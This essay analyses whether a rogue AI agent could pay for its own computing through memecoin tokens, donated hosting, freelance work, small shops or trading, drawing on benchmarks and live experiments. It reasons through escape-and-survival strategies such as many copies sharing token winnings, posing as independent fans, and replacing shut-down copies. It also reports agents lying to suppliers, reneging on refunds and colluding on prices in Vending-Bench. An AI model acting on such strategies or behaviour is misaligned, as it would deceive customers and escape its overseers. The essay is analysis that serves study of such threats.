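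Buyers of tokens from 11 projects had lost a combined $191.7 million by the end of February 2026, counting unsold tokens at their latest price. About 62% of their 925,323 wallets had lost money. Truth Terminal was one of only two projects whose buyers were ahead in total, but 54% of its buyers' wallets had still lost money. People who lost money on one AI token have less reason to buy the next, so each launch may reduce demand for later ones.

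None of this shows that an agent can manage alone. Every agent in the wider survey by Yu and colleagues had an identifiable team or a group of voting token holders running it. Yu and colleagues also could not tell from the blockchain whether software or a person had started a given transaction.

Spore.fun was a more direct test. Developers from the computing network Phala launched it in December 2024 as a contest in which AI agents had to earn enough to keep running. Under the rules described in *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), each agent issued a memecoin on Pump.fun, promoted it on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the agent had to delete itself.

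The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By May 2025, all of them were gone. The original survived with $114,072 in its wallet, enough to run on the inexpensive model for at least three and a half years if it could sell its assets for that much. Its survival is the best evidence so far that an agent can fund itself with a token for some months, though it had the advantage of being the first and most famous of its line.

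Much of the damage came from snipers, traders who watched the parents' public wallets and bought up each new coin at launch, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers responded by having an agent launch seven candidate coins and keep the one that snipers had bought least, but legitimate buyers of the other coins complained. A later version launched coins at random times and announced each coin's address only once the early buying looked natural. Humans designed these defences, so the agents were less independent than the contest rules suggest.

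Qu and colleagues observe that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually memecoins, which leaves them exposed to changes in a platform's policies. A Spore.fun agent relied on Pump.fun to issue its coin and on X to find buyers, so a suspended X account could have suddenly ended its income. A second coin would offer little protection, because AI tokens peaked and fell at about the same time.

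There is still little evidence from 2026. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post that year about agents that copy themselves, describes "innumerable token launches" among users of OpenClaw, a popular free program for running agents. The author says many attempts at self-funding fail and some succeed, but hype is hard to separate from fact, partly because people sell guides to making money with OpenClaw. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, lists self-sustaining agents with their own tokens among the areas with the least existing work.

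### Judging the route by its winner

Truth Terminal is famous because it made money, so its success is weak evidence of how the next agent would do. A fair estimate would count every agent that asked for gifts or issued a token, including those nobody noticed. Even the agents in the table are a favourable selection, because Yu and colleagues could include only those with a known treasury and a trading history.

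The wider memecoin market gives some idea of the odds that a token will gain value. People had created over 3 million tokens on Pump.fun by November 2024, about seven a minute, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025). *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) followed the prices of some 20,000 memecoins on four blockchains for three months. About a third fell, a third rose, and the rest did not trade. On Solana, where GOAT trades, half fell. These figures probably understate the losses, because they leave out 361 coins with no updated price, many of which had probably become worthless.

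Many Pump.fun coins fail much faster than that. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) counts a coin as collapsed when its reserve, the money that backs trading in it, falls by half from a peak of at least 8 SOL, Solana's own currency. Depending on the period, 11% to 28% of eligible coins collapsed, and 5% to 24% collapsed within a minute of the peak. Coins that never attracted 8 SOL could not count as collapsed, so the remainder were not all successes. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026) warns that measured success depends on how researchers collect the data, so any single survival rate for Pump.fun should be read with caution.

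With odds like these, the average income can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 agents each launch a token, and one ends up with $1 million it can spend while the others get nothing. The average income is $1,000, but 999 agents can't pay their first bill. Launching tokens would work better for a group that shared its winnings, because $1 million would run about 32 to 110 agents for a year on the inexpensive model. A rogue AI with many copies could therefore launch many tokens at little cost and share the money from any that succeeded, though each new launch would make the others less novel.

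### When promotion becomes manipulation

An agent with a large following could praise a token it holds and then sell. Whether this counts as honest income depends largely on what it tells its followers. Under the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, it is market manipulation to take a position in a crypto-asset, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect on the price, unless the speaker properly discloses the conflict of interest at the same time. The rule covers assets that trade on a regulated platform or are the subject of an application to trade on one.

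The rules are different in the United States, where staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities. The law requiring paid promoters of securities to disclose their payment would therefore not usually apply, though laws against fraud still do. The Federal Trade Commission's guides on endorsements also call for disclosure of any connection to a seller that would affect how far people trust a recommendation, and a free product can be such a connection. A creator who sends an agent a million coins in the hope of a mention is arguably giving it a free product. If the agent then recommends the coin, it should say in the post where its coins came from, and a wallet that followers could look up is a weak substitute.

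Even with disclosure, an agent commits fraud if it makes false claims about a token or trades between its own wallets to make the token look popular. An agent with many copies could also have them pose as independent fans, which would deceive buyers even if each copy admitted to owning the token.

The honest version would be an agent that says it holds a token and will sell some every month to pay for its servers. The pool described in the last section gives a rough idea of how this would affect the price, which varies with the square of the dollars in the pool:

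*new price / old price = ((D − x) / D)²*

Here *D* is the dollars in the pool at the start and *x* is the dollars the agent takes out. Under the assumptions used earlier, GOAT's pools held about $261,000 on the dollar side in 2026. Taking out $31,000 over a year would lower the price by 22% if nobody else traded. If the pool held $20,000, the agent could not get the $31,000 it needs for the year, however many coins it owned.

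Other holders would expect the sales and might sell first. They also have reason to doubt a creator's promises, because *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) finds that Pump.fun creators systematically drive up the price of their coins and then sell their holdings. It attributes this partly to the platform's design, which rewards creators for selling before a coin moves to an ordinary trading pool.

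### Gifts of computing

Supporters could also give an agent somewhere to run, so it wouldn't have to sell tokens or pay a hosting company. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up only about 50 kilobytes. A copy can run on the free service of a company such as Oracle or Render and send its questions to a model elsewhere. But by the earlier estimates, using even the inexpensive model constantly costs at least 20 times as much as a small server.

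A supporter who paid for the model, or ran an open-weight one at home, would therefore be giving something far more valuable. Most home computers can only run models weaker than those priced earlier, but there is no rent to pay and the owner may barely notice the electricity. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that people might help because an agent persuaded or paid them, or out of misguided ideology. It mentions one young entrepreneur who wants to release self-replicating agents, and says that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, tried without success to explain why this was a bad idea.

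A company might have commercial reasons to help. Phala's team built Spore.fun, and the agents paid to run on Phala's machines, so the contest also advertised the company's service.

An agent that lives on donated computing is not self-funding, because the host is its sponsor, but it may not need to be. However, it can't save computing to live on later, as it could with gifts of money, and a host who loses interest can switch off the machine the same day. The agent would need other hosts ready to take over, each willing to run a program that nobody controls.

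## Paid work: freelance projects and small businesses

Clients who buy a logo or a bug fix care about quality and price, and need not care whether the seller survives. Paid work could therefore continue after the curiosity and sympathy behind most gifts fade. But an agent that supports itself this way has to compete with people and other agents, and do a lot besides the work itself.

### One job, from advert to payment

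On Upwork, a website where clients advertise jobs and freelancers bid for them, an agent would look for jobs it could finish at a profit, then write a proposal and name a price. If the client chose it, it would do the work, send the files and make any changes the client asked for. Once the client approved, Upwork would take its commission and pay the rest into an account whose owner had passed an identity check. The client would then leave a rating that later clients could see.

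Researchers have studied these steps very unevenly:

| Step | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Finding a client | Nothing in the main freelance benchmarks, which hand the agent its jobs |
| Winning the bid | Whom clients hire among human freelancers |
| Doing the work | Success rates on hundreds of real past jobs |
| Handling revisions | Only a substitute, in which a second AI criticises the draft |
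| Getting paid | Nothing; the "earnings" in benchmarks are sums that nobody pays |
| Keeping a reputation | How much ratings and job history help human freelancers |

Data on human freelancers are mildly encouraging for a newcomer. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 49,610 people and about 2.26 million of their Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, and the hourly rate became more useful.

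A rogue AI would have no track record, so it benefits if clients give less weight to track records and more to price. But the change is small enough that a good record keeps most of its value, and the agent would have to win its first jobs by charging less.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the work itself. The researchers, mostly from the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gave AI agents 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. The projects included architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs, audio editing and data analysis.

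The researchers started from Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped those that didn't suit a standard test. Some needed physical labour, some took too long to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and some were hard to inspect in a web browser, such as programming the server side of a website. That left 43 categories. The researchers advertised for freelancers in each one and paid them an average of $41 for a sample of past work, made up of the client's brief, any files the client had supplied and the finished product. They also added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. After removing unsuitable samples, they had a final set covering 23 of Upwork's categories.

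The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects cost thousands of dollars. Dividing the average cost by the average time gives about $22 per hour of human work.

Three evaluators compared each AI product with the professional's version. They decided by majority vote whether it met the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Some clients would be less strict, because a real client has no professional version to compare with and might accept a slightly worse logo at half the price.

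In other ways the test is easier than freelancing. The agent doesn't have to find the job, and it gets a brief that the researchers have checked for missing material. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires talking to the client or joining a team, so no client changes the request halfway through or questions the result. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this test and two others are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs from start to finish.

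At launch in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Many failures were basic. Evaluators found that 35.7% of the AI submissions were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. One typical fault was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which also leads the ranking in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Decoder gave 16.1% for Fable 5, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty from using only 240 projects. A score of 15.8% means about 38 successes, and the same model could easily score anywhere from 11% to 21% on another set of similar projects.

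Some of the improvement comes from better equipment. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. An agent working for itself could use the same method, so the results are a fair measure of what it might do, though it would also have to pay for the second AI.

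Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Finishing some jobs well enough to get paid is easier than meeting that standard, so the result doesn't rule out an AI earning a modest living.

The leading systems in the ranking all depend on models whose owners can cut off a rogue AI's access. The ranking includes no open-weight models, such as MiniMax's M2.5, on which the earlier estimate of roughly $3 an hour was based. Combining the expensive model's success rate with M2.5's running cost would therefore be a mistake.

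### What an attempt has to earn

For freelance projects, the break-even condition comes down to one line:

*success rate × fee ≥ cost per attempt*

At a $200 fee, an attempt brings in an average of $5 with a 2.5% success rate and $31.60 with a 15.8% success rate. The agent makes a profit only if it spends less than that on each attempt. The researchers set a maximum budget for each project but have not reported average spending alongside the scores, so the table shows what the agents would have to charge to break even if they spent the maximum every time.

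| Agent | Success rate | Expected income from a $200 job | Maximum spending per project | Fee needed to cover the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | $5.00 | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $12.50 | $50 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $16.70 | $50 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $31.60 | $150 | $950 |

Actual spending must be lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose budgets that most projects would not use up. Fable 5 would cover its costs on $200 jobs if its average attempt cost less than about a fifth of its budget. It may have, but the published results don't give enough information to tell.

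Fable 5 has a higher expected income than its predecessors, but it can also cost more to run. It succeeds nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8, yet if both spend their full budgets, an agent using Fable 5 needs higher fees to break even. So a rising score alone doesn't show that agents are getting closer to covering their costs.

Larger jobs look more promising. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall, and if anything rose slightly, on projects that took people longer. If Fable 5 succeeded equally often at every price, the average fee of $632.60 would bring in $100 per attempt. But that assumption may not hold, because the projects Manus completed in the launch results paid less than average. They were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money for 2.5% of the projects. Manus made about $7 per attempt, compared with nearly $16 if its completed projects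 had paid the average fee.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of getting hired. Suppose each bid costs the agent $1 to research and submit, it wins one bid in twenty, and the platform keeps 10% of the fee. These numbers are invented but not outlandish. The agent would spend an average of $20 on bids for each job it wins. Fable 5's expected income from a $200 job would fall to $28.44 after commission. Subtracting the $20 leaves $8.44 to pay for doing the work, less than half of what the agent spent on bids.

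Reputation probably limits such an agent more than money does. An agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time disappoints 84% of its clients and has an 18% chance of failing all of its first ten jobs. Some clients would ask for corrections before rejecting the work, which could rescue a few jobs at extra cost. Even so, a new account with a string of angry reviews would struggle to get an eleventh job. The simple formula leaves out this loss of clients, so it overstates what an unreliable agent can earn.

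The agent could avoid this by taking only jobs it can do well, but it would have to identify them correctly. The Center for AI Safety reports that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. It also built an automated judge, adjusted to match human verdicts on older models, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators passed only 6.25%. An agent that trusted this judge would expect to earn an average of $35.80 from each $200 job it attempted, but would actually earn $12.50. If each attempt cost $25, it would expect an average profit of $10.80 and instead lose $12.50.

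One of GPT-5.5's products shows why such a judge fails and how poor freelance work can become deceptive. A client asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. If an agent sent such a picture to a paying client as a view of the 3D model, it would be deceiving the client, whether or not it intended to.

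### Software, the likeliest speciality

Software has long been the most promising field for an agent, partly because a program can test whether code works. In February 2025 OpenAI published *SWE-Lancer*, by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, which used 1,488 real Upwork jobs worth $1 million in total, all from Expensify, which makes software for business expenses. In about half of the jobs the model had to write code, and in the rest it had to choose the best of several freelancers' proposals, as a manager would. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did work worth about $400,000. It solved 26.2% of the coding jobs in the public selection.

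A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 81.4% of this benchmark's coding jobs, so the 2025 result is out of date. At that rate, a $200 fee would bring in $163 per attempt on average, far more than the $50 maximum in the newer Remote Labor Index tests. If real jobs went as well as the benchmark, software work would easily pass the break-even test.

But the benchmark removes most of the competition. Expensify normally describes a problem in public and gives the job to one of the freelancers who propose solutions, whereas the agent in the test is simply given the job. Expensify's code and many of the fixes are also public, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training. And companies usually want a programmer who will answer questions about the code a month later.

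The coding scores show why an average across all kinds of freelance work can mislead. An agent that is very bad at floor plans can still be very good at repairing a website. In the Remote Labor Index, the early successes were also concentrated in a few areas, including sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

### Agents that run shops

An agent with a shop doesn't have to bid for every job, but it has to buy stock, set prices and turn down people who want things for free. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, tried this in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes how a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 named Claudius ran a small shop made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment.

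Claudius chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs did the physical work. In about a month the shop's net worth fell from around $1,000 to less than $800. Employees talked Claudius into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It turned down an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. For a while it told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up.

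Claudius also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. These false statements look like confusion, since none of them made the shop money, but a supplier or customer who relied on them would still have been harmed.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second agent acted as its chief executive. Anthropic says loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The chief executive helped less than the tools did and approved most requests for generous treatment. Claudius was also ready to agree to a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures.

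A version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost hundreds of dollars that winter after reporters persuaded it to give away its stock. The reporters treated this as a game, but people would try the same thing for profit on an agent that held its own money. Anthropic also supplied the premises, the model and curious customers for the shop in its own offices, so a profitable week there doesn't show that the shop could fund itself.

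Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. In *Vending-Bench*, from February 2025, Backlund and Petersson gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. Some runs made money, while in others the model misunderstood a delivery date, began acting erratically and never recovered. A later edition simulates a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average.

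That is a gain of roughly $7,500, enough to run an agent constantly on the inexpensive model for three to ten months at the prices given earlier. An agent with one vending machine doesn't need to work constantly, so the business could plausibly cover the cost of running the agent if real customers and suppliers behaved like the simulated ones.

But Opus 4.6 made some of its profit dishonestly. Andon Labs reported that the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and that it told suppliers it bought only from them when it didn't. In a version with several competing machines, it arranged with rivals to keep prices up and directed them to expensive suppliers. Its instructions had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it sometimes appeared to realise that it was in a simulation, so the result doesn't show what it would do in a real shop. Still,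 a good score on a business test can include money that an honest agent would have paid out.

In April 2026 Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired staff, but Andon Labs formally employs them and holds the shop's three-year lease. Running a shop is a more realistic test of management than running an office fridge. But rent and wages make it far harder to break even, and most of those costs are unrelated to keeping an AI running. A rogue AI trying only to survive would do better with a business that had no premises.

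### Is one narrow field enough?

Sceptics argue that an agent's costs will exceed its earnings, so it will need a human to make up the difference. The results so far give them a good case. The best agents in the ranking still fail at most freelance projects, and the real shops have needed people to carry boxes, supply accounts and correct expensive mistakes. Small errors also accumulate over a long job, because an agent builds each step on what it wrote before.

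Qu and colleagues accept that this is a real obstacle for now, but reply that one narrow field would be enough. Their argument is sound but limited. A plumber can earn a living without knowing how to draw up a will, and a 15.8% average across 23 kinds of work could include one in which the agent nearly always succeeds.

Qu and colleagues have weaker evidence that agents can already earn money. They describe the Remote Labor Index as showing agents completing freelance projects on Upwork, but the agents worked on copies of old projects and no client paid them. They also cite a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, who said that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. At M2.5's price for output tokens, a 1,000-token post costs about a quarter of a cent to generate, so the claim is believable and the profit margin could be large.

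The $200 also comes from one person's account of one good week. It is income before costs, and a person built the agent. A website that pays for readers can change its rates or remove machine-written posts, and an agent publishing 2,000 a week would give the site's operators a reason to. The freelance benchmarks and shop experiments also lack audited accounts showing an agent's income from work after paying for its own computing.

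Besides a high success rate, a suitable field would need jobs that are easy to check, so that the agent didn't ruin its reputation with work it wrongly believed was finished. The jobs would have to pay enough to cover the cost of bids and failures. Clients would also need a reason to hire the agent instead of giving the task to the same model themselves, which is the hard condition to meet. For example, an agent could easily earn money by separating a voice from a backing track, but only while clients don't know that a cheap program can do it.

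### What many agents would do to fees

Human wages set a rough ceiling on what clients will pay while people are the main competition. If many agents can do a job, they will undercut one another until the fee is close to what an attempt costs divided by the chance that it succeeds:

*lowest sustainable fee = cost per attempt / success rate*

If each attempt at a job costs an agent $50 and 15.8% of attempts succeed, the agent must earn about $316 per completed job to break even. At a success rate of 80%, it needs $62.50. Better models therefore make jobs easier to finish but also reduce what they pay, since competing agents can charge less. An agent gains from an improvement only until its rivals have it too, and anyone can rent the same model the same day.

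At that price the fee covers an agent's costs on average but adds nothing to its reserve. Qu and colleagues expect such agents to push down wages in work that clients can divide into standard digital tasks, especially junior programming, since a copy costs little to start and works all day. By the same argument, the agents would also push down their own income, as would a rogue AI whose copies all bid for work in its one profitable field.

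Demand could grow enough to soften this. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. But both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work, and the clients may be paying more for human judgement about how to use AI. An agent selling routine work should expect something closer to what SmarterArticles reports from Siddiq and Zhang's figures, a shift in demand towards cheaper freelancers.

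When fees can't fall, agents compete for access to the work. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built small simulated worlds in which six agents shared three paid computer-security puzzles a day. The agents earned units of "energy", lost some every day and with every call to the model, and dropped out when they ran out. In some worlds, an elected agent decided who got the puzzles. The elected agents assigned more work to themselves, and some agents traded votes for promises of work.

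In the 12 main worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. Their charges over the same period came to about 3,840 units, based on the daily rate and number of calls that Zhang and Shang report. Their earnings covered about a quarter of that, and they relied mainly on the 38 units that each had received at the start. They ran a deficit because they solved too few puzzles. Enough work was available, since each day's puzzles paid a total of 70 units, more than twice what six agents typically used.

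Lending helped some of the agents for a while. Of 34 transfers to agents that could not afford the next day's charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to pay it. Rogue copies could also lend to one another to get through an unlucky week, but lending cannot save a group whose members are all losing money.

A rogue AI would also have higher costs than its legitimate rivals. In the earlier example, replacing copies that hosts had shut down added a fifth to running costs. If that raised the cost of an attempt from $50 to $60, the agent would need a fee of $380, while an authorised competitor running the same model under an ordinary cloud contract could accept $316. To win work at the higher price, the rogue AI would have to be better at the work or find clients that nobody else had reached.

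## Trading

An AI that trades doesn't have to find clients, do an interview or get its work approved. Cryptocurrency exchanges never close, and they publish prices in a form that a program can read directly. Qu and colleagues list trading among the ways an agent could support itself, and cite several research projects that built trading agents.

An AI needs money to start trading, whereas it could start freelancing with almost none. It pays a fee on each trade and loses the spread, the gap between the price at which it can buy and the lower price at which it can sell. Many of the traders it deals with are professional firms with better data and faster connections. If the AI takes two minutes to reconsider an offer, a faster firm can accept the offer as soon as it becomes a bad one for the AI. These firms can also use the same models. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they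 still fall short)* reports that the latest language models could price simple scenarios and outline basic strategies when the trading firm gave them the exam its interns take.

In some markets, traders as a group can't make money. One side's gain on a futures contract or a bet is the other side's loss, so together they lose whatever they pay in fees. Shares are different because companies make profits, and someone who holds a wide range of shares can benefit without any skill at trading.

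### How much capital an agent needs

To live on its profits without using up its capital, an agent needs

*capital ≥ yearly running cost / yearly net return*

To fund itself by trading, an agent must cover its computing costs from its net return, which is what remains after trading fees and losses. Running constantly for a year at a dollar an hour costs $8,760, so an agent earning a 10% annual return would need $87,600 in capital. At the more realistic cost of $25,000 to $31,000 a year, it would need $250,000 to $310,000. With $50,000, the size of Andreessen's gift, it would have to earn 17.5% a year to cover the lower cost and 50% to 62% to cover the higher ones.

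A trading agent may not have to run constantly, though. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) replayed 416 market situations to several leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Running all 416 cost $8.25 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. An agent making one such decision every 15 minutes would therefore spend about $700 a year on the Qwen model or $17,000 on Fable 5. To cover that with a 10% annual return, it would need about $7,000 or $170,000 in capital, plus enough to cover its server. Trading is thus one of the few kinds of work where an agent might lose little by using a cheap model, but it would still have to earn the 10% return.

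### Going broke with a positive average return

The formula assumes the same return every year. If an agent instead gains 40% in a good year and loses 20% in a bad one, and the two are equally likely, its average return is still 10%. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts with $87,600 and withdraws $8,760 at the end of each year, first when two good years precede two bad ones and then when the bad years come first.

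| End of year | Good years first | Bad years first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $113,880 | $61,320 |
| 2 | $150,672 | $40,296 |
| 3 | $111,778 | $47,654 |
| 4 | $80,662 | $57,956 |

Without withdrawals, the agent would have finished with $109,885 in either order. With them, early losses do lasting damage, because the bills stay the same while the capital shrinks. After two bad years, the agent needs a return of nearly 22% to stay level. If its capital falls below $21,900, even a 40% gain won't cover the next bill, and the agent is certain to run out of money.

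The 10% average also overstates how fast the money normally grows. A good year followed by a bad one multiplies it by 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 over two years, or about 5.8% a year. The agent withdraws 10% of its original capital each year, so its savings usually shrink. Under a standard approximation, it has roughly an 80% chance of eventually going broke, though often only after more than a decade. Starting with twice as much money would reduce that chance to about 50%.

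Leverage can make this happen in days. It means taking a position larger than the money put up for it, which multiplies gains and losses proportionally. At 20 times leverage, a 5% move against the position wipes out the stake, and the exchange normally closes the position slightly before that.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1. Its first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures on the exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts follow the price of a cryptocurrency, have no expiry date and let a trader bet on a rise or a fall. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every model had the same instructions and received fresh market data every two or three minutes, but no news.

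One of Claude's trades shows how much risk the models took. With about $10,300 in its account, Claude used 20 times leverage to buy $67,000 worth of bitcoin contracts. A fall of 3.8% would have cost it the roughly $3,300 it had put up, although it had set an order to sell after a fall of 1.5%. Bitcoin rose 2.8% instead, and Claude made about $1,800 before fees in less than 16 hours, but it still finished the season with a large loss.

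| Model | Result after 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that the models together lost $16,829, or 28% of their money. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, about 43% of what it would have gained without them. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, but it would have lost more than $4,300 even without them. Fees had been an even bigger problem in trial runs before the season, when the models kept taking tiny profits that fees wiped out. Nof1 then told them to trade less often and in larger amounts, and introduced leverage.

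Qwen's profit would have paid for about a month of constant work on the inexpensive model, using the higher estimates of its cost. But the profit isn't good evidence that Qwen could support itself by trading. On 27 October both Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money, and they lost most of the gain the following week. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated traders that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had done by that point. If six such traders had entered the contest independently, there would have been a 47% chance of at least one matching it.

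A contest this short can't separate skill from luck. Investors often measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary from year to year. As a rough rule,

*strength of evidence = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)*

and a result of about 2 is the usual minimum for ruling out luck. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is a good long-term record, needs four years to reach it. Over 17 days, a trader would need a ratio above 9. Nof1 itself warns that one short run does not establish which model trades best.

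A second round, season 1.5, ran for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of American technology shares. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes four parallel contests, with $10,000 for each model in each contest. One had no special rules, one required strict limits on losses, one let the models see their rivals' results, and one allowed the most leverage. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), and together the models lost about a third of their $320,000.

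Four of the six profitable accounts belonged to Grok 4.20, which made money in every contest, according to an announcement by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, quoted by ForkLog. It gained 12.1% on average, but 34.6% in the contest where it could see its rivals' results, so its average in the other three was 4.6%. The contests covered the same fortnight and the same shares, so one lucky view of technology stocks could explain all four profits.

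Qwen, which had won the first season with 43 trades, made 1,418 in one of these contests, while Grok made 158 under the same instructions. A model's behaviour in one market therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour in another. Sina reports that by late November 2026 Nof1 had not started a second full season, but that it plans a longer one with web search and a model of its own. Azhang told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software around them. His company is building software for trading agents, so he has a commercial reason to think so, but his contests support the first part of the claim.

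### Thousands of trading agents

Larger trials make luck easier to rule out. Barton and colleagues describe a trial on a platform run by their employer, DX Research Group, where people set up their own trading agents. In early 2026, 3,505 accounts traded 12 memecoins with real cryptocurrency for 21 days. All the agents used the same Qwen model, and only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. The platform charged an unusually high 2.3% per trade, so a coin had to rise 4.8% after purchase for an agent to break even.

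The agents also tended to do the same thing at the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour. Running many copies may therefore not spread a rogue AI's risk, because copies running one model may all make the same mistake, leaving none with money to lend to the others.

Fees alone can't explain the losses on the group's second platform, where agents traded perpetual futures from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Barton and colleagues calculate that the agents lost $217,000 in the first seven weeks at a standard fee, and would have lost $148,000 with no fee. In one week in August, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary human traders on the same exchange. The sample came from a leaderboard, which may overstate how well human traders do, but the simulation also overstated the agents' results by ignoring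 some of the costs of real trading.

About 74% of the money lost on losing trades came from the 3.2% of positions whose losses grew so large that the exchange would have closed them by force. The agents typically used five times leverage regardless of how volatile the coin was. Automatically closing each position after a 2% fall or a 4% rise would have improved the results, but not enough to produce a profit.

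Barton and colleagues also ran pairs of agents with identical settings, one acting 15 minutes after the other. In one pair, one agent lost $88 while the other gained $21. In another, one gained $17 and the other lost $38. Differences this large can come from timing alone, so a ranking based on one run per model means little.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested several designs of trading agent in live share and cryptocurrency markets, and found that the design of the software around the model affected results more than the choice of model. In *LiveMACE* (2026), five leading models traded with pretend money for about 30 days in April and May, and the models that used their tools best often ranked lower on returns.

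### Tests on past prices

Researchers normally test a trading strategy by calculating how it would have done in the past, which lets them cover ten years in an afternoon. This can make a language model look like a better trader than it is, because the model may remember from its training which shares went up. *StockBench* (2025) asked GPT-5 about Apple's share price in 2021, and the model described the trend correctly without searching the web.

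*DatedGPT* (2026) measured the effect of leaked knowledge by comparing models trained only on text from before the test period with models that had also seen later text. With the later text, one model's Sharpe ratio rose from 3.20 to 3.65 and another's from 0.86 to 1.46, but a third, weaker family of models did not improve. The effect is too uneven to correct by subtracting a fixed amount from published results. A strategy that does well without leaked knowledge can still fail in practice if the test assumes prices that the agent could not have got.

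One remedy is to hide the clues, as Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *From Knowing to Doing* by removing company names and dates from Chinese stock-market data. To check the disguise, they had ten attackers try to identify the companies, and none succeeded more than 3% of the time. Their test also separates a model's skill at choosing shares from gains it would have made because the whole market, or a whole type of share, went up. An agent can fund itself from either, but gains from a rising market last only while the market keeps rising.

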